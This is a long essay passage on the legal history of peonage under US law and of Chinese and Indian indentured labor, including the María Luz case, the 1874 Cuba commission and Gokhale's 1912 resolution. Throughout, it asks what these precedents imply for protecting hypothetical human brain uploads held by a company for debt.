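Prosecutors made little use of the Act for the next thirty years. By the end of that period, employers across the South were holding Black workers for debt, and judges disagreed about whether Congress had outlawed this. In *United States v. Eberhart* (1899), the defendants were accused of holding Black workers as peons in Georgia. Judge Newman reasoned that the Act "was aimed at a system", the one known from New Mexico, so an employer might escape the Act because Georgia had no such system. Thomas Jones, a judge in Alabama, disagreed in the *Peonage Cases* (1903). He thought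 Congress had meant to prevent the condition itself, however an employer brought it about.

Jones was right, I think most readers of the statute would agree, since Congress had named every state and territory.

The Act was still obscure in 1905, 38 years after it passed. That year Charles Swayne, a federal judge in Florida, had to explain to jurors what peonage was, and he acknowledged that some of them might never have heard of the statute.

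### From Clyatt to Pollock

Samuel Clyatt went from Georgia to Florida in 1901 to fetch two Black workers, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, who he said owed him money. A jury convicted him of returning them to peonage. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could punish private individuals under the Thirteenth Amendment, even if no state law supported what they did. But the Court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had charged Clyatt with "returning" the men to peonage without proving that they had been peons before.

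Southern states had meanwhile found ways to compel labor through the criminal courts. An employer could traditionally sue a worker who quit for damages, which was little use if the worker had no money. Hershaw complained in *Peonage* that a series of new laws in the former slave states had done away with the principle that the remedy was a suit for damages. Defenders of the laws replied that nothing in the South resembled the Mexican system.

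Alonzo Bailey, a Black farmhand in Alabama, agreed to work for a year at $12 a month and took a $15 advance. He left after a little over a month. Alabama made it a crime to take an advance with intent to defraud the employer, and presumed that intent if a worker quit without repaying. The state's rules of evidence kept Bailey from testifying about what he had intended. The court fined him $30 and costs, with 136 days of hard labor if he could not pay.

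In Bailey v. Alabama (1911), the Supreme Court struck down the presumption. Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that a state could not use a presumption of fraud to compel labor that it could not compel directly. He also set aside the fact that Bailey was Black, and said the Court would judge the law as if New York or Idaho had passed it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that a fine for breaking a labor contract gave the worker a stronger reason to honor it but did not make him a slave. His argument is weaker because farmhands earning $12 a month usually could not have paid the fine.

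United States v. Reynolds (1914) concerned people already convicted of a crime. An Alabama court fined Ed Rivers for petty larceny, and with costs he owed $58.75. He could have worked this off for the county in 68 days. Instead, an employer named Reynolds paid the debt, and Rivers agreed to work for him for almost ten months at $6 a month. Rivers quit after about a month. A court convicted him of breaking the agreement and fined him one cent, plus $87.05 in costs. A second employer paid this, and Rivers owed him more than fourteen months of work.

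Alabama's defenders could cite the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for criminal punishment. The Supreme Court held that the exception did not apply, because Rivers was working to repay a private employer, not to serve his sentence. The justices described him as chained to "an ever-turning wheel of servitude".

These decisions did not end the practice. In 1919, eight years after Bailey, Florida passed a law much like Alabama's. It was still using the law in 1943, when it prosecuted James Pollock for taking a $5 advance and not doing the work. He pleaded guilty and got a $100 fine, or sixty days in jail if he could not pay. Florida argued that the law's presumption of fraud had played no part, since there had been no trial. In Pollock v. Williams (1944), the Supreme Court struck down the whole law anyway, because the presumption might have made him plead guilty. Justice Robert Jackson wrote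 that a worker's main defense against bad pay and treatment is the right to change employers.

### The Justice Department changes course

Federal prosecutors brought some cases between 1905 and 1941 but turned away many more complaints. One reason was Brewer's definition in Clyatt, which made debt the "basal fact" of peonage. If an employer held workers with guns and dogs but no one could prove a debt, prosecutors often concluded they had no case. Many were also content to leave the matter to local authorities, who seldom acted, and southern juries were reluctant to convict white employers.

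On December 12, 1941, five days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Attorney General Francis Biddle sent federal prosecutors a circular telling them to stop dropping peonage complaints just because there was no debt, and to rely on the laws against slavery and involuntary servitude as well. Congress had not changed the law. The Justice Department had set up a civil rights unit in 1939, and once the country was at war, officials worried that enemy propaganda would exploit the treatment of Black Americans.

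That timing is discouraging for anyone who expects a good statute to be enforced automatically. The government had received the same complaints for decades, and it acted on them because ignoring them had become more embarrassing.

### Kozminski and the offense of 2000

Debt was no longer necessary, but prosecutors still had to prove compulsion. Robert Fulmer and Louis Molitoris, two men with intellectual disabilities, worked on the Kozminski family's dairy farm in Michigan seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day. The family paid them $15 a week at first and later nothing. The men lived in squalor, cut off from other people, and the family told them not to leave.

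In United States v. Kozminski (1988), the Supreme Court held that psychological pressure was not enough to prove involuntary servitude without physical force, legal process or a threat of either. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor worried that a wider test would criminalize a parent who got an adult child to work in the family business by threatening to withdraw affection. But she added that a victim's vulnerability could affect what counted as force or legal coercion, so threatening an immigrant with deportation might qualify. An appeals court had read the law more narrowly in 1964. Soifer recounts that it overturned the conviction of a chicken farmer who had used threats of deportation to keep a Mexican worker from leaving, reasoning that the worker still had a choice, "however painful".

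In response, Congress created a forced-labor offense in 2000. It covers anyone who knowingly obtains a person's labor through threats of serious harm, through a scheme to make the person fear such harm, or by abusing the legal process. In 2008 Congress specified that serious harm can be psychological, financial or reputational, if it would make a reasonable person in the victim's position keep working. The 2000 law also raised the maximum sentence for peonage to twenty years.

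### Banning a practice

To convict under the Peonage Act, a prosecutor has to prove what the employer did, whatever the victim's race, citizenship or origins. That is why an act prompted by reports from New Mexico could protect Black farmhands in Alabama, and why Hughes could set Bailey's race aside in one sentence. Dred Scott had to show that he belonged to the political community before a federal court would hear his complaint, but Gordon and Ridley did not, partly because the government brought the case.

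This approach looks promising for uploads because a legislature could forbid a way of treating them without first deciding what they are, which might be easier than passing a law on personhood. It would still have to define an upload, but could do so in technical terms, as a program that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain.

The existing Act covers only persons. Congress banned holding "any person" in peonage, and the U.S. Code's *Peonage abolished* (2024) keeps those words. The forced-labor offense also requires a person, and the insurance company would still deny that its upload is one.

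So the Act is more useful as a model for a new statute than as a source of present rights. A legislature copying its method would have to leave out the word "person" or define it, for this purpose, to include uploads.

Only prosecutors can enforce a criminal law, and Soifer reports that federal courts have refused to allow private suits under the Peonage Act unless a state was somehow involved. He thinks this is a mistake, and his argument is strong, because the Thirteenth Amendment covers private conduct. Victims of forced labor have been able to sue under a different statute since 2003. For an upload, a right to sue through a next friend could matter more than heavier sentences for offenders, since prosecutors may have no interest in its case.

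### The upload's bill

Suppose the insurance company worries about slavery laws and decides to pay its upload. It credits the upload $20 an hour for processing claims, but charges it $200,000 for the scan that created it, $15 an hour for computing time and $10 a day for storage.

The upload works 16 hours a day and earns $320. It runs around the clock, so each day it owes $360 for computing, plus $10 for storage. Its debt starts at $200,000 and grows by $50 a day. After a year it owes $218,250, or $228,250 if the company adds five percent interest on the opening balance.

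To break even before interest, the upload would have to work 18 and a half hours a day. If it never stopped working, it would gain $110 a day and could clear the original debt in about five years. But the company sets the prices, and could turn that gain into a loss of $10 a day by raising the computing charge to $20 an hour. If the company paused the upload for a year, the upload would earn nothing and owe another $3,650 for storage.

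Mariana Jaremillo was held under a similar arrangement. Her master set the value of her labor and kept the accounts, and her supposed debt came to more than two years' work. An upload is worse off in one way, because it runs up charges simply by being conscious.

The charges alone do not make this peonage, because under Clyatt a creditor may keep an account and sue for what it is owed as long as the debtor can stop working. The company would say that servers cost money and that everyone has to pay for what keeps them alive. It would also say that it has never threatened the upload and simply does not run programs whose bills are unpaid.

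That is a serious argument, and it shows how uploads differ from the workers in the old cases. Bailey could eat somewhere else after he left the farm, but an upload that stops working still needs a machine to run on, and the only one it has belongs to its creditor. A prosecutor would have a better chance under the 2000 offense than under Kozminski, because a warning that the upload will be switched off is surely a threat of serious harm if the upload can be harmed.

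Jackson's point in Pollock suggests a partial remedy. The upload could change employers if the company had to transfer it on request to any other host willing to run it. But the new host must not be able to buy the debt along with the upload. Employers in New Mexico routinely did that, and Ed Rivers owed more after the second employer paid his costs than he had after the first did.

Another approach is to limit the debt. An 1828 decree in the Mexican state of Coahuila and Texas, which Benedict quoted, forbade masters to advance a servant more than a year's wages and required them to show the servant the account on request. At 16 hours a day, this upload's yearly wages are $116,800, so the scanning charge alone would exceed the limit. But bookkeeping rules can regulate bondage without ending it. The same decree let masters shackle disobedient servants for up to four days.

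The bill also creates a problem for the company, because claiming a debt treats the upload as something able to have duties, and so as a legal person. In 1875 the Supreme Court denied a former slave his promised share of some cotton, ruling that a slave could not make a contract and that any agreement with him was "an utter nullity". By the same reasoning, if the upload is only a file, it cannot owe money. A careful company would call the charges internal accounting and never ask the upload to agree to them.

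### Can a copy owe its original's debt?

Suppose the claims handler had borrowed $50,000 from the company while she was alive and promised that her upload would work off the debt. The company says the upload remembers taking the money and must repay it.

Peonage law in New Mexico offers some help. Benedict wrote that a dead servant's children did not have to serve in the parent's place, and that Mariana Jaremillo, once grown, could not be bound to service for her father's debt without her consent. Shortridge treats the decision as outlawing servitude passed down through families, which slightly overstates it, since the court decided the case on Romero's lack of evidence. In another case that Shortridge describes, a master tried to hold his own daughter because her mother was a peon, and the court refused to let him.

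If an upload is like a child or an heir, it does not owe the labor. The company will answer that the upload is the same person who signed. But the company can make more copies, and if each of a hundred copies is the borrower, the company could try to collect $5 million on a loan of $50,000. The sensible rule would make the debt payable only once, whoever pays it, but it would not settle which copy has to do the work.

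The Peonage Act makes the puzzle less important because it forbids forcing a person to work off a debt, whether or not the debt is genuine and no matter who incurred it. Bailey really had taken the $15. An upload covered by the Act could therefore accept that it was the handler, admit the debt and still refuse to work. The company could then sue for the money, but an upload that owns nothing has little to lose.

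Voluntary agreement does not change this either. In 1857, as Soifer relates, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts let a young woman return to slavery in Tennessee after a ten-minute interview, because overruling her choice would be "a denial of her freedom". A company could present a contented copy to a judge and make the same argument. Under the Act, the judge would have to ask whether the copy could later change its mind. That would test consent better than an interview, particularly if the company chose which copy the judge interviewed.

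Still, practice in New Mexico often differed from the law. Kiser writes that masters could force children to work after a parent died, despite Benedict's view of the law. In 1933, 66 years after Congress banned peonage, a thirteen-year-old named Gonzales went to work on a New Mexico ranch to repay $50 that his mother had borrowed for his brother's wedding. Reséndez writes that he worked off the debt in less than three months and then stayed on for 50 cents a day. The owner was supposed to put the money in an account for Gonzales's old age, but Gonzales later said that he never saw a statement.

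### The statute and its record

The Act abolished peonage in 1867, but the practice continued, and prosecutions were so few that the Act might seem to have had no effect. In 1951 the legal scholar Jacobus tenBroek wrote that few people had ever successfully invoked the Thirteenth Amendment's promise of freedom, and Reséndez agrees that the results were very modest.

The number of prosecutions probably understates the Act's effect. Kiser says that most of New Mexico's peons were free by the 1870s, largely because of the Act, and Shortridge says that masters quickly turned them into low-paid wage workers. Both claims could be true despite the small number of prosecutions, because peonage depended on magistrates to return runaways and on courts to order debtors back to work. Once Congress had voided the laws behind those orders, masters had to hold their peons without official help. Some managed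 to do so. Reséndez cites a twentieth-century estimate that 40 to 50 percent of rural workers in some northern counties were in "semi-peonage".

This suggests that the Act's clause voiding laws and customs may be a more useful precedent for uploads than its criminal penalties. A company that holds uploads for debt would want courts to enforce its contracts, recognize its security interest in their files and order other hosts to return them. A statute could deny the company all of this without any prosecutions. But the company would need the courts' help less than a New Mexico landowner did, because an upload cannot run away from a server that the company controls.

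Penalties would therefore still matter, but imposing them would depend on jurors like those in Taos. If millions of people held shares in companies that ran uploads, or used an upload to do their taxes, a prosecutor might have trouble finding twelve jurors who did not benefit from the practice.

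## Official inquiries and the end of indentured coolie labor

The courts of the sugar colonies mostly sided with employers, so indentured Indian and Chinese laborers depended on outsiders learning how they lived. Several governments sent investigators or questioned witnesses. The resulting records are among the best evidence about coolie labor, although they did less to end it than one might expect.

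### Two trades in labor

Indian indenture began around 1834, as Britain was abolishing slavery in its empire and planters in Mauritius were looking for workers to replace the people they had enslaved. It took more than 1.6 million people to Mauritius, the Caribbean, Natal, Fiji and other places, including French and Dutch colonies. After more than 17 percent of the passengers died on some early voyages, British authorities tightened the shipping rules. Officials licensed the recruiters, registered the recruits before magistrates and appointed a Protector of Immigrants in each colony.

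The Indian politician Gopal Krishna Gokhale, an opponent of indenture, gave one of the clearest accounts of its terms in a speech of March 4, 1912, printed in the Government of India's *Abstract of Proceedings of the Council of the Governor General of India* (1912). Recruits usually signed for five years. They had to live on the employer's estate, get a permit before leaving it and do whatever tasks he set. Gokhale thought the worst term, which the written agreements left out, was that special colonial laws made breaking the contract a crime. A laborer could get two or even three months in prison with hard labor for carelessness or for an impertinent gesture to an overseer.

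The Chinese trade to Cuba and Peru lasted only from 1847 to 1874, and private companies ran it. Tinsman's *Freeing Chinese Men on the María Luz* reports that 141,000 people had left China for Cuba and 127,000 for Peru by the end of the trade. Hu-DeHart's *Chinese Coolie Labor in Cuba in the Nineteenth Century* gives lower figures of 125,000 and 95,000. Deaths at sea explain the gap for Cuba, since only about 125,000 people survived the voyage and roughly one passenger in nine died.

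These contracts ran for eight years, and most of the workers went to plantations. In Cuba, where slavery remained legal until 1886, they worked alongside slaves. Their pay stayed at four pesos a month, while a free laborer could earn twenty in the 1840s and forty in the 1860s.

### Free in name

Laws abolishing slavery did not clearly cover these workers. Each had a contract, a wage and a date when he would be free. In the 1912 debate W. H. Clark, who answered Gokhale for the government, said that a slave was "the absolute possession and chattel of his master", whereas the indentured laborer had freely accepted terms that officials had explained to him.

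A court that reasoned this way could uphold harsh contracts even where the constitution banned involuntary servitude. Hawaii's constitution had such a ban, with an exception for crime like the one in the Thirteenth Amendment. In 1891 a Japanese laborer named Mioshi and the Hilo Sugar Company asked the kingdom's supreme court to settle a dispute over his contract. According to the Hawaiian Reports, the majority found the Masters and Servants Law consistent with the ban, and one judge dissented.

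A recruit's signature could be poor evidence of consent. By the 1860s most Chinese recruits for Latin America left from Macao, a Portuguese colony, where recruiters locked them in warehouses called barracoons until they signed. Portuguese rules required an official to check that each man consented and to have the contract read aloud in Chinese. Edmund Hornby, a British judge, watched the procedure and described it in a memorandum that Tinsman quotes. Many of the recruits were drunk or drugged with opium, and some had their arms tied behind them. Guards "kicked and punched" them into a theater, where an officer read questions to five or six at a time in rapid Portuguese, with no translation. The guards then drove the men back to the barracoon and made them sign.

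The contract of a 22-year-old named Li Chiong began with his declaration that he was acting "of my own free will and accord". It then bound him to do any kind of work his employer might require, and to serve anyone who later bought or inherited the contract.

### The María Luz

Li Chiong's contract survives because he never reached Peru. In July 1872 his ship, the *María Luz*, stopped at Yokohama for repairs after a storm, carrying 218 Chinese men, twelve boys and an eight-year-old girl. A man named Mo-hing jumped overboard and swam to a British warship. The British handed him over to the Japanese authorities, who returned him to the ship. The captain, Ricardo Herrera, had him whipped and cut off his queue, the long braid that Chinese law required men to wear.

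After the British chargé d'affaires saw Mo-hing's condition and complained, Japan's foreign ministry assigned a magistrate, Ōe Taku, to investigate. On August 26 Ōe found that Herrera had abused his passengers and held them on board by force. He pardoned Herrera, but by then the men and boys were on shore. Herrera sued Li Chiong and one of the boys for breach of contract, hoping to get all 230 passengers back.

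Ōe ruled against him on September 27. He said Japan's policy was that nobody under its protection could be taken abroad without their free consent, and that a contract for that purpose was void. He also found that recruiters in Macao had obtained the signatures by fraud and force. Ōe then rejected the argument that a worker with wages and a fixed term could not be a slave. If a country freed all its slaves at fifty, he said, they would still be slaves until then. Masters also owed slaves food and shelter, so an employer's promise to provide for his workers did not prove that they were free.

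Ōe was most concerned that the employer could transfer the contract. A man whose contract could pass to a buyer, an heir or a creditor was "no longer a person but a chattel".

This test is clever but does not work in every case. The boys' contracts forbade transfer, so Ōe had to free them on the narrower ground that Herrera could sue only the guardian who had signed. The Hawaiian court noted that Mioshi's employer had not transferred his contract, which would have weakened any appeal to Ōe's reasoning. Many ordinary workers also have their contracts change hands when another company buys their employer, but unlike Li Chiong, they can resign. Whether a worker can leave is a better test, and American courts treated it as decisive in the peonage cases.

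Herrera's lawyer pointed out that Japan itself enforced contracts that bound girls to brothels for years. Ōe called these a "peculiar domestic institution", a phrase Americans had used for slavery, and said they had no bearing on sending people abroad. The Japanese government soon abolished long brothel contracts. But the girl on the *María Luz*, recorded as María, had stayed on board all along. The court never asked to see her contract or asked what she wanted. After a Chinese official demanded her release, Ōe finally sent someone to fetch her, but Herrera had left with her the day before.

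Ōe said he had left María with Herrera because the captain was her legal guardian and she seemed well fed, but Herrera was also the guardian of the twelve boys. Tinsman argues that the court took a girl's domestic and sexual service for granted. She also allows that the court may have feared raising María's case would draw attention back to the brothel contracts. Either way, nobody in court applied the rule that freed the boys to María, though it covered her too.

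### The commission to Cuba

China's government had been slow to help its subjects in Latin America. Workers in Peru wrote petitions in Chinese that reached Beijing only because American diplomats passed them on. According to Ng's *The Chinese Commission to Cuba (1874)*, officials at first expressed sympathy but did nothing. Then a local governor refused to let a Spanish company open a recruiting station, and Spain demanded $300,000 in compensation. Prince Gong, who ran the foreign office, asked the envoys of seven countries whether the reports of abuse were true. None would confirm them on the record. The Dutch minister told him that China could stop the emigration if it had "undoubted proof".

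The commission's job was to get that proof. Robert Hart, the British head of China's customs service, wrote 51 questions for it. Its leader, Chen Lanbin, spoke the workers' dialects and came from the province where most of them had been recruited. Prince Gong added two customs officials, one British and one French, partly so that Spain could not call the commission biased.

The commissioners met in Havana on March 17, 1874, and left on May 8. They spent nineteen days questioning workers there, then traveled to seven other towns, visiting plantations, warehouses and prisons. They took 1,176 individual depositions, received 85 group petitions and noted the injuries they saw, including missing ears and fingers.

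Nearly 90 percent of the witnesses said they had gone to Cuba against their will. Employers ignored the contracts with the help of local officials. A worker who had served his eight years still needed a certificate from his employer, who could refuse it on the pretext of sick days or debts. Without it, he could end up in a government depot, mending roads or digging fortifications for little or no pay. Of the 676 witnesses who had finished a first contract, all but five had done forced public work. According to Ng, fewer than 2 percent of the Chinese workers in Cuba returned home.

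The commissioners looked for witnesses in prisons and depots as well as on plantations, so their sample probably overstates how many former workers ended up in a depot. Still, there is strong evidence that workers often were not freed after their eight-year terms. Even if only a tenth of those who had served their time were sent to depots, the promise of eventual freedom, on which the whole legal defense of the system relied, would have been unreliable.

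The Cuba Commission's findings appeared in English, French and Chinese as *Chinese emigration*, a 236-page volume printed in Shanghai. Hart made sure that newspapers got the material. Spain's envoy protested that the commissioners had added an American lawyer to the team without notice and were not in Beijing for him to cross-examine. His second complaint was fair, since nobody had tested the testimony by cross-examination. But in June 1876, Bourke, a British foreign office minister, told the House of Commons that a dispatch from the consul in Havana confirmed the report "in many particulars", though its account was less severe. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said he had never read a more painful report.

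In an 1877 treaty with China, Spain agreed to release the Chinese workers still under contract, pay former workers' fares home and accept a Chinese consul in Havana.

The report came too late to stop the ships, although Ng credits it with bringing down the trade. China had stopped emigration to Cuba before the commission sailed, as Bourke told Parliament, and Portugal closed the recruiting business in Macao in 1874. Prince Gong did not send the report to foreign diplomats until February 1875. It very likely did help to free the people already in Cuba.

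### Inquiries into Indian indenture

British officials started investigating Indian indenture almost as soon as it began. After critics denounced it in Parliament in 1837, the government suspended emigration and appointed a committee of four in Calcutta. Three members wanted to end the system for good. The fourth recommended letting it resume with safeguards. Parliament followed his advice with only about 150 members present, and emigration restarted in 1842.

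Indentured emigration stopped and restarted many times after that. Recruiting for Jamaica alone had been suspended three times by 1870 and resumed again in 1878. Gokhale thought this showed a government torn between sympathy for planters and respect for humane standards.

A British committee under Lord Sanderson conducted the last big inquiry before the First World War and reported in 1910. The secretary of state had asked it to consider emigration from India and where the empire could most usefully encourage it. Gokhale complained that this assumed emigration should be encouraged. The committee sat for 71 days and heard 83 witnesses, among them governors, magistrates, doctors and missionaries. It rejected the comparison of indenture with slavery and recommended that indenture continue, with reforms.

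But the committee doubted that most emigrants understood what awaited them. Its report described recruiters who hung around bazaars, picked up men who had quarreled with their families or could not find work, and exaggerated the prospects abroad.

The evidence about prosecutions was worse. British Guiana had fewer than 10,000 indentured workers in 1907–1908, and their employers brought 3,835 complaints against them. There were about 21 convictions for every hundred workers. In Fiji, more than 90 percent of charges ended in conviction. Clark, who defended the system in 1912, called such figures "disquieting". He suggested that some recruits were unfit for farm work and kept reappearing in court, and that Trinidad's rules forced employers to report deserters promptly. Those explanations may account for some of the cases, but a system that relied on this many prosecutions was plainly holding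 many workers who wanted to leave.

Some of the strongest criticism came from officials who had run the system. A Mauritius magistrate named Bateson told the committee that he had become "merely a machine for sending people to prison". He said workers could not prove that an employer had beaten them because their witnesses worked for the same man and were afraid to speak. The committee responded that Bateson had taken too narrow a view of his duties and could have done more to help.

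The protectors varied in how independent they were of the planters. Commander Coombs, the protector in Trinidad, was a planter and said "we" when he spoke of planters. Before inspecting an estate, he notified its manager, who then went around with him. Hill, a protector in the Straits Settlements, found that many workers were dying and insisted that planters follow the health regulations. The colony removed him before his term ended and had to pay him £2,500 for the remainder.

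George Fitzpatrick, a barrister who represented Trinidad's Indian community, described how four overseers on one estate had beaten several workers, including a pregnant woman who then miscarried. The court fined the overseers, but when four workers assaulted an overseer, it sentenced them to hard labor.

### From Gokhale's resolution to 1920

In 1910 Gokhale persuaded the governor general's legislative council to support a ban on sending indentured workers to Natal, mainly as retaliation for South Africa's treatment of Indians. Two years later he asked the council to end indenture everywhere.

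Much of his speech was about contracts. India already had laws protecting peasants from unfair loans and land sales, on the theory that poor and illiterate people could not bargain equally with moneylenders. He asked why the government did not similarly protect people who could be imprisoned under labor contracts. He offered to drop most of his objections if the government removed the criminal penalties, though he believed the system could not work without them.

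Gokhale also objected that the system degraded India. He said people in the colonies that used it called every Indian a coolie, whatever their position. Sir Vithaldas Thackersey, who supported him, said other nations singled out India as the one country that tolerated such treatment of its people.

Clark replied that poverty was a worse bondage than any contract, and that indenture gave adventurous people a way out of it. A ban, he said, would be "so harsh an interference with the liberty of the subject". He saw no contradiction in ending indenture in Assam, which the government had already decided to do, while allowing it overseas. Workers in Assam, he said, were close to home and under Indian law. Gokhale thought this reasoning was backward, because the government could at least watch what happened in Assam.

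The resolution lost by 22 votes to 33. All 22 supporters were Indian, including Muhammad Ali Jinnah, who later founded Pakistan. Most of the opponents were British officials. Coolitude's *The Abolition of Indentured Labour Migration* reports that the viceroy nevertheless agreed to take early steps toward abolition.

In 1915 C. F. Andrews and W. W. Pearson, two English associates of Gandhi, went to Fiji to investigate for themselves. Their report, published the next year, condemned the system and emphasized the suicides and the shortage of women. Colonial rules required only forty women for every hundred men. Madan Mohan Malaviya moved another resolution against indenture in March 1916, and the government promised to end the system once it had alternatives in place.

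The government stopped recruitment in March 1917 under wartime powers. It was short of ships and wanted the men for the army. The remaining contracts ended by the start of 1920, although Coolitude notes that one last shipment of workers went to Mauritius in 1925.

### Was it slavery?

The historian Hugh Tinker called Indian indenture "a new system of slavery" in a 1974 book of that name, borrowing the phrase from a British minister of 1840. He was referring to deception by recruiters, estates that workers could not leave, and criminal penalties. Others, including David Northrup and Pieter Emmer, emphasize that many migrants had reasons to go and did better abroad than they would have at home. They see indenture as closer to other long-distance migration, in which poor people also had to find a way to pay for the journey.

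Both sides can find support in the 1912 debate. Clark said that death rates among indentured workers were lower than in the United Provinces, where many of them came from. This comparison is misleading because recruits were mostly working adults, while a province also contains infants and old people. Workers returning from British Guiana in 1910 brought £9,252 with them. A missionary with 41 years in Trinidad thought the system made its laborers more independent, and a visiting official found that the laborers' children were healthier and better educated in the ways of the world than their relatives in India.

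The average returning worker had saved about 150 rupees in five years, which Gokhale calculated as two and a half rupees a month. He said Bombay millworkers could save more. But most of the recruits were probably not choosing between Fiji and a Bombay mill, so his comparison is a little unfair too.

Fremantle, a member of the Sanderson Committee, offered more direct evidence that workers approved of the system: 475 who had gone home to India had emigrated again the year before. Gokhale asked how many had returned altogether, and added that these people often no longer fit into village life. He also recalled Coombs's testimony that planters did not want experienced workers back because they might turn newcomers against the system. That fear suggests that workers who had experienced indenture thought less of it than its defenders did.

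Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different stages of a worker's experience. Success after indenture is weak evidence of what a worker could do during it, and a man who gladly signed could still be imprisoned for leaving. It seems right to call the Cuban system slavery, since employers bought and sold the contracts and could prevent them from ending. The word is probably too strong for the British colonies around 1910. Gokhale himself conceded that indenture was not actual slavery, though he called it "not far removed from it".

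### American bans

On February 19, 1862, during the Civil War, Congress prohibited Americans from carrying coolies in American ships. The law resembled earlier bans on the slave trade, and some of its supporters cared about the workers. Peter Parker, an American envoy to China and a former missionary, had compared conditions on the ships to those of the Atlantic slave trade.

Other opponents cared more about competition. Humphrey Marshall, another American envoy, was a Kentucky planter who warned Washington in 1853 that a Chinese laborer cost only $80 a year, "far below the cost of slave labor", and that growers in Latin America would undersell the American South. He wanted to stop the coolie trade partly to protect plantations that used slaves.

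In the same year as the federal ban, California legislators taxed Chinese residents under an act whose title included the words "to protect Free White Labor against competition with Chinese Coolie Labor". Most Chinese immigrants there had not signed contracts like Li Chiong's. Many had borrowed their fare from brokers and worked to repay it, and historians disagree about how free they were. Calling them all coolies let politicians present hostility to Chinese people as opposition to bondage.

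The Page Act of 1875 went further by banning anyone from bringing people from China, Japan or other Asian countries to the United States without their free and voluntary consent to hold them to a term of service. It also banned importing women for prostitution. In practice it mainly restricted Chinese women, including wives, whom American consuls questioned about their morals before letting them sail. It gave no new rights to people whom brokers or brothel keepers already held in San Francisco. In 1882 Congress barred Chinese laborers from immigrating, even if they came voluntarily.

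In the Slaughter-House Cases, Justice Miller named Chinese coolie labor as a kind of slavery that the Thirteenth Amendment would make void, but Congress would soon try to keep the people this would protect out of the country.

### What ended indenture

The inquiries gathered testimony that might otherwise have been lost, but governments often had good evidence for decades without acting on it. Three of the four investigators in Calcutta had condemned Indian indenture before 1842. Bateson's testimony and the figures from British Guiana had already been published when the council rejected Gokhale's resolution. A government that wants to continue a practice can usually respond to an inquiry by correcting the abuses it reports instead of ending the practice.

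Pressure from the sending countries seems to have mattered more than the inquiries. China and India supplied the workers and could cut off the supply, so Spain had to negotiate with a Chinese government that European powers had repeatedly defeated. The government of India had the same power over the British colonies, but British officials controlled it, and they used the power only for limited purposes until Indian politicians made indenture a question of national honor. Gokhale's speech contained little that the Sanderson Committee had not heard, but by 1916, unlike in 1910, each further year of indenture was reducing support for the government in India.

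The war then determined when indenture ended. The government had already promised abolition a year earlier, but it had set no date, and the planters wanted time to find other workers. Without the war, recruitment could easily have continued into the 1920s.

### An upload's contract

The insurance company could arrange a far better signing than the ones in Macao by giving the claims handler a lawyer, a month to reconsider and a recording of her answers. The company still would not know whether the upload consents, because the upload would not exist until after she had died.

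Careful disclosure before the scan might also leave out what matters most. Indian recruits heard their contracts explained twice but were not told that they could go to prison for breaking them. A scanning contract could likewise describe the work but omit the company's power to pause or copy the upload, or to restore it to an earlier state whenever it refused an instruction. Even if the contract mentioned these powers, a signature would be poor evidence of how the upload felt after processing its first thousand claims.

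Under Ōe's test, the upload's position looks very bad, because the company can sell it and creditors can seize it if the company fails. But Ōe's ruling, like Mansfield's, would help an upload only once a court accepted it as a person. Until then, the company could sell it like any other software.

Gokhale's offer to Clark suggests a more practical rule. The law could let companies make uploads under contract but refuse to enforce the contract against an upload that wants to stop. As with debts for computing time, this would give the upload little protection if the company switched it off for stopping.

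### No consul in Havana

The workers in Cuba were subjects of a state that could demand to see them. When a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would protest to Spain, Bourke said the government had no duty to do so, because the quarrel was between a European power and the subjects of an Eastern ruler. An upload would be worse off than the workers, since no state has yet claimed uploads as citizens.

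The handler's own country might take an interest, particularly if her family asked. But it could not threaten to cut off the supply of workers, as China did, because a company with one scan can make as many workers as its computers can run, without going through a foreign port. The kind of pressure that worked best in the nineteenth century is therefore not available for uploads.

A country could appoint an official to visit uploads and speak for them, much as the British colonies appointed protectors. The careers of Coombs and Hill suggest that such an official should own no shares in upload companies, and that neither the industry nor a government that depends on it should be able to dismiss the official.

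Uploads might also find allies with other motives. Human claims handlers who lost their jobs would have the same reason to oppose uploads that Marshall had to oppose the coolie trade. They might campaign for a ban on making uploads, and they could honestly call it an antislavery measure. But their problem would end once companies could no longer replace them with uploads. Freeing the existing uploads might not help them, since a free upload could still compete for work.

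A ban on new uploads could make matters worse for those already running, because each would become more valuable and its owner would have more reason to keep it. Partly because labor was scarce, Cuban employers held on to workers whose contracts had ended. After the ships stopped in 1874, the people on the plantations still had to serve out their contracts, the last of which ended in 1882. In India's case, the remaining contracts ended almost three years after recruitment did.

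A law that prohibited only new scans would also leave a company free to copy the scans it already had. Any ban would need to cover copying, set a date by which existing uploads could refuse to work, and specify who pays for their servers after that. The treaty of 1877, which made Spain pay for the workers' passage home, is a reasonable model. The equivalent for uploads might be several years of computing time at the company's expense.

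### Witnesses whom the employer controls

Spanish officials set the hours of the Cuba commission's visits to prisons and warehouses, and planters knew in advance when it was coming. These conditions make the damaging testimony more believable, since owners had time to prepare and workers who complained risked punishment once the commissioners left. Praise for employers would have been weak evidence under the same conditions.

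Not every detail was necessarily accurate. Many of the men from the *María Luz* told such similar stories that the British chargé d'affaires, who was on their side, privately worried that some had been invented. The men had good reason to persuade the court, which might otherwise have sent them back to the ship. But the stories may also have been similar because the same recruiters used the same tricks on everyone, as Hornby's account of the signings suggests.

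The commissioners could check some claims against evidence that frightened or hopeful witnesses could not easily change. They saw scars, and they could compare workers' accounts with the text of the contracts. Governments in the British colonies had also counted prosecutions for their own purposes. These counts are convincing partly because they did not depend on workers' testimony. But they include only the cases employers chose to take to court, so they would omit an overseer who whipped workers instead.

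An investigator could not assume that an upload's complaints are more credible because its employer controls it. A planter could frighten a worker into silence, but the worker still knew what he thought. The insurance company might be able to alter an upload until it sincerely liked its work. It could also present its most contented copy to the investigator and then erase the conversation from that copy's memory. Complaints would be open to doubt too, because a competitor or an unhappy engineer might have altered the upload.

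Investigators would therefore need the machine's logs as well as the upload's answers. The logs might show how often the company had paused or reset an upload, and whether it deleted copies soon after they objected. The investigators should pick the copies they interview and arrive unannounced, unlike Commander Coombs. Because the company would keep the logs, an outside body would have to hold duplicates from the beginning.

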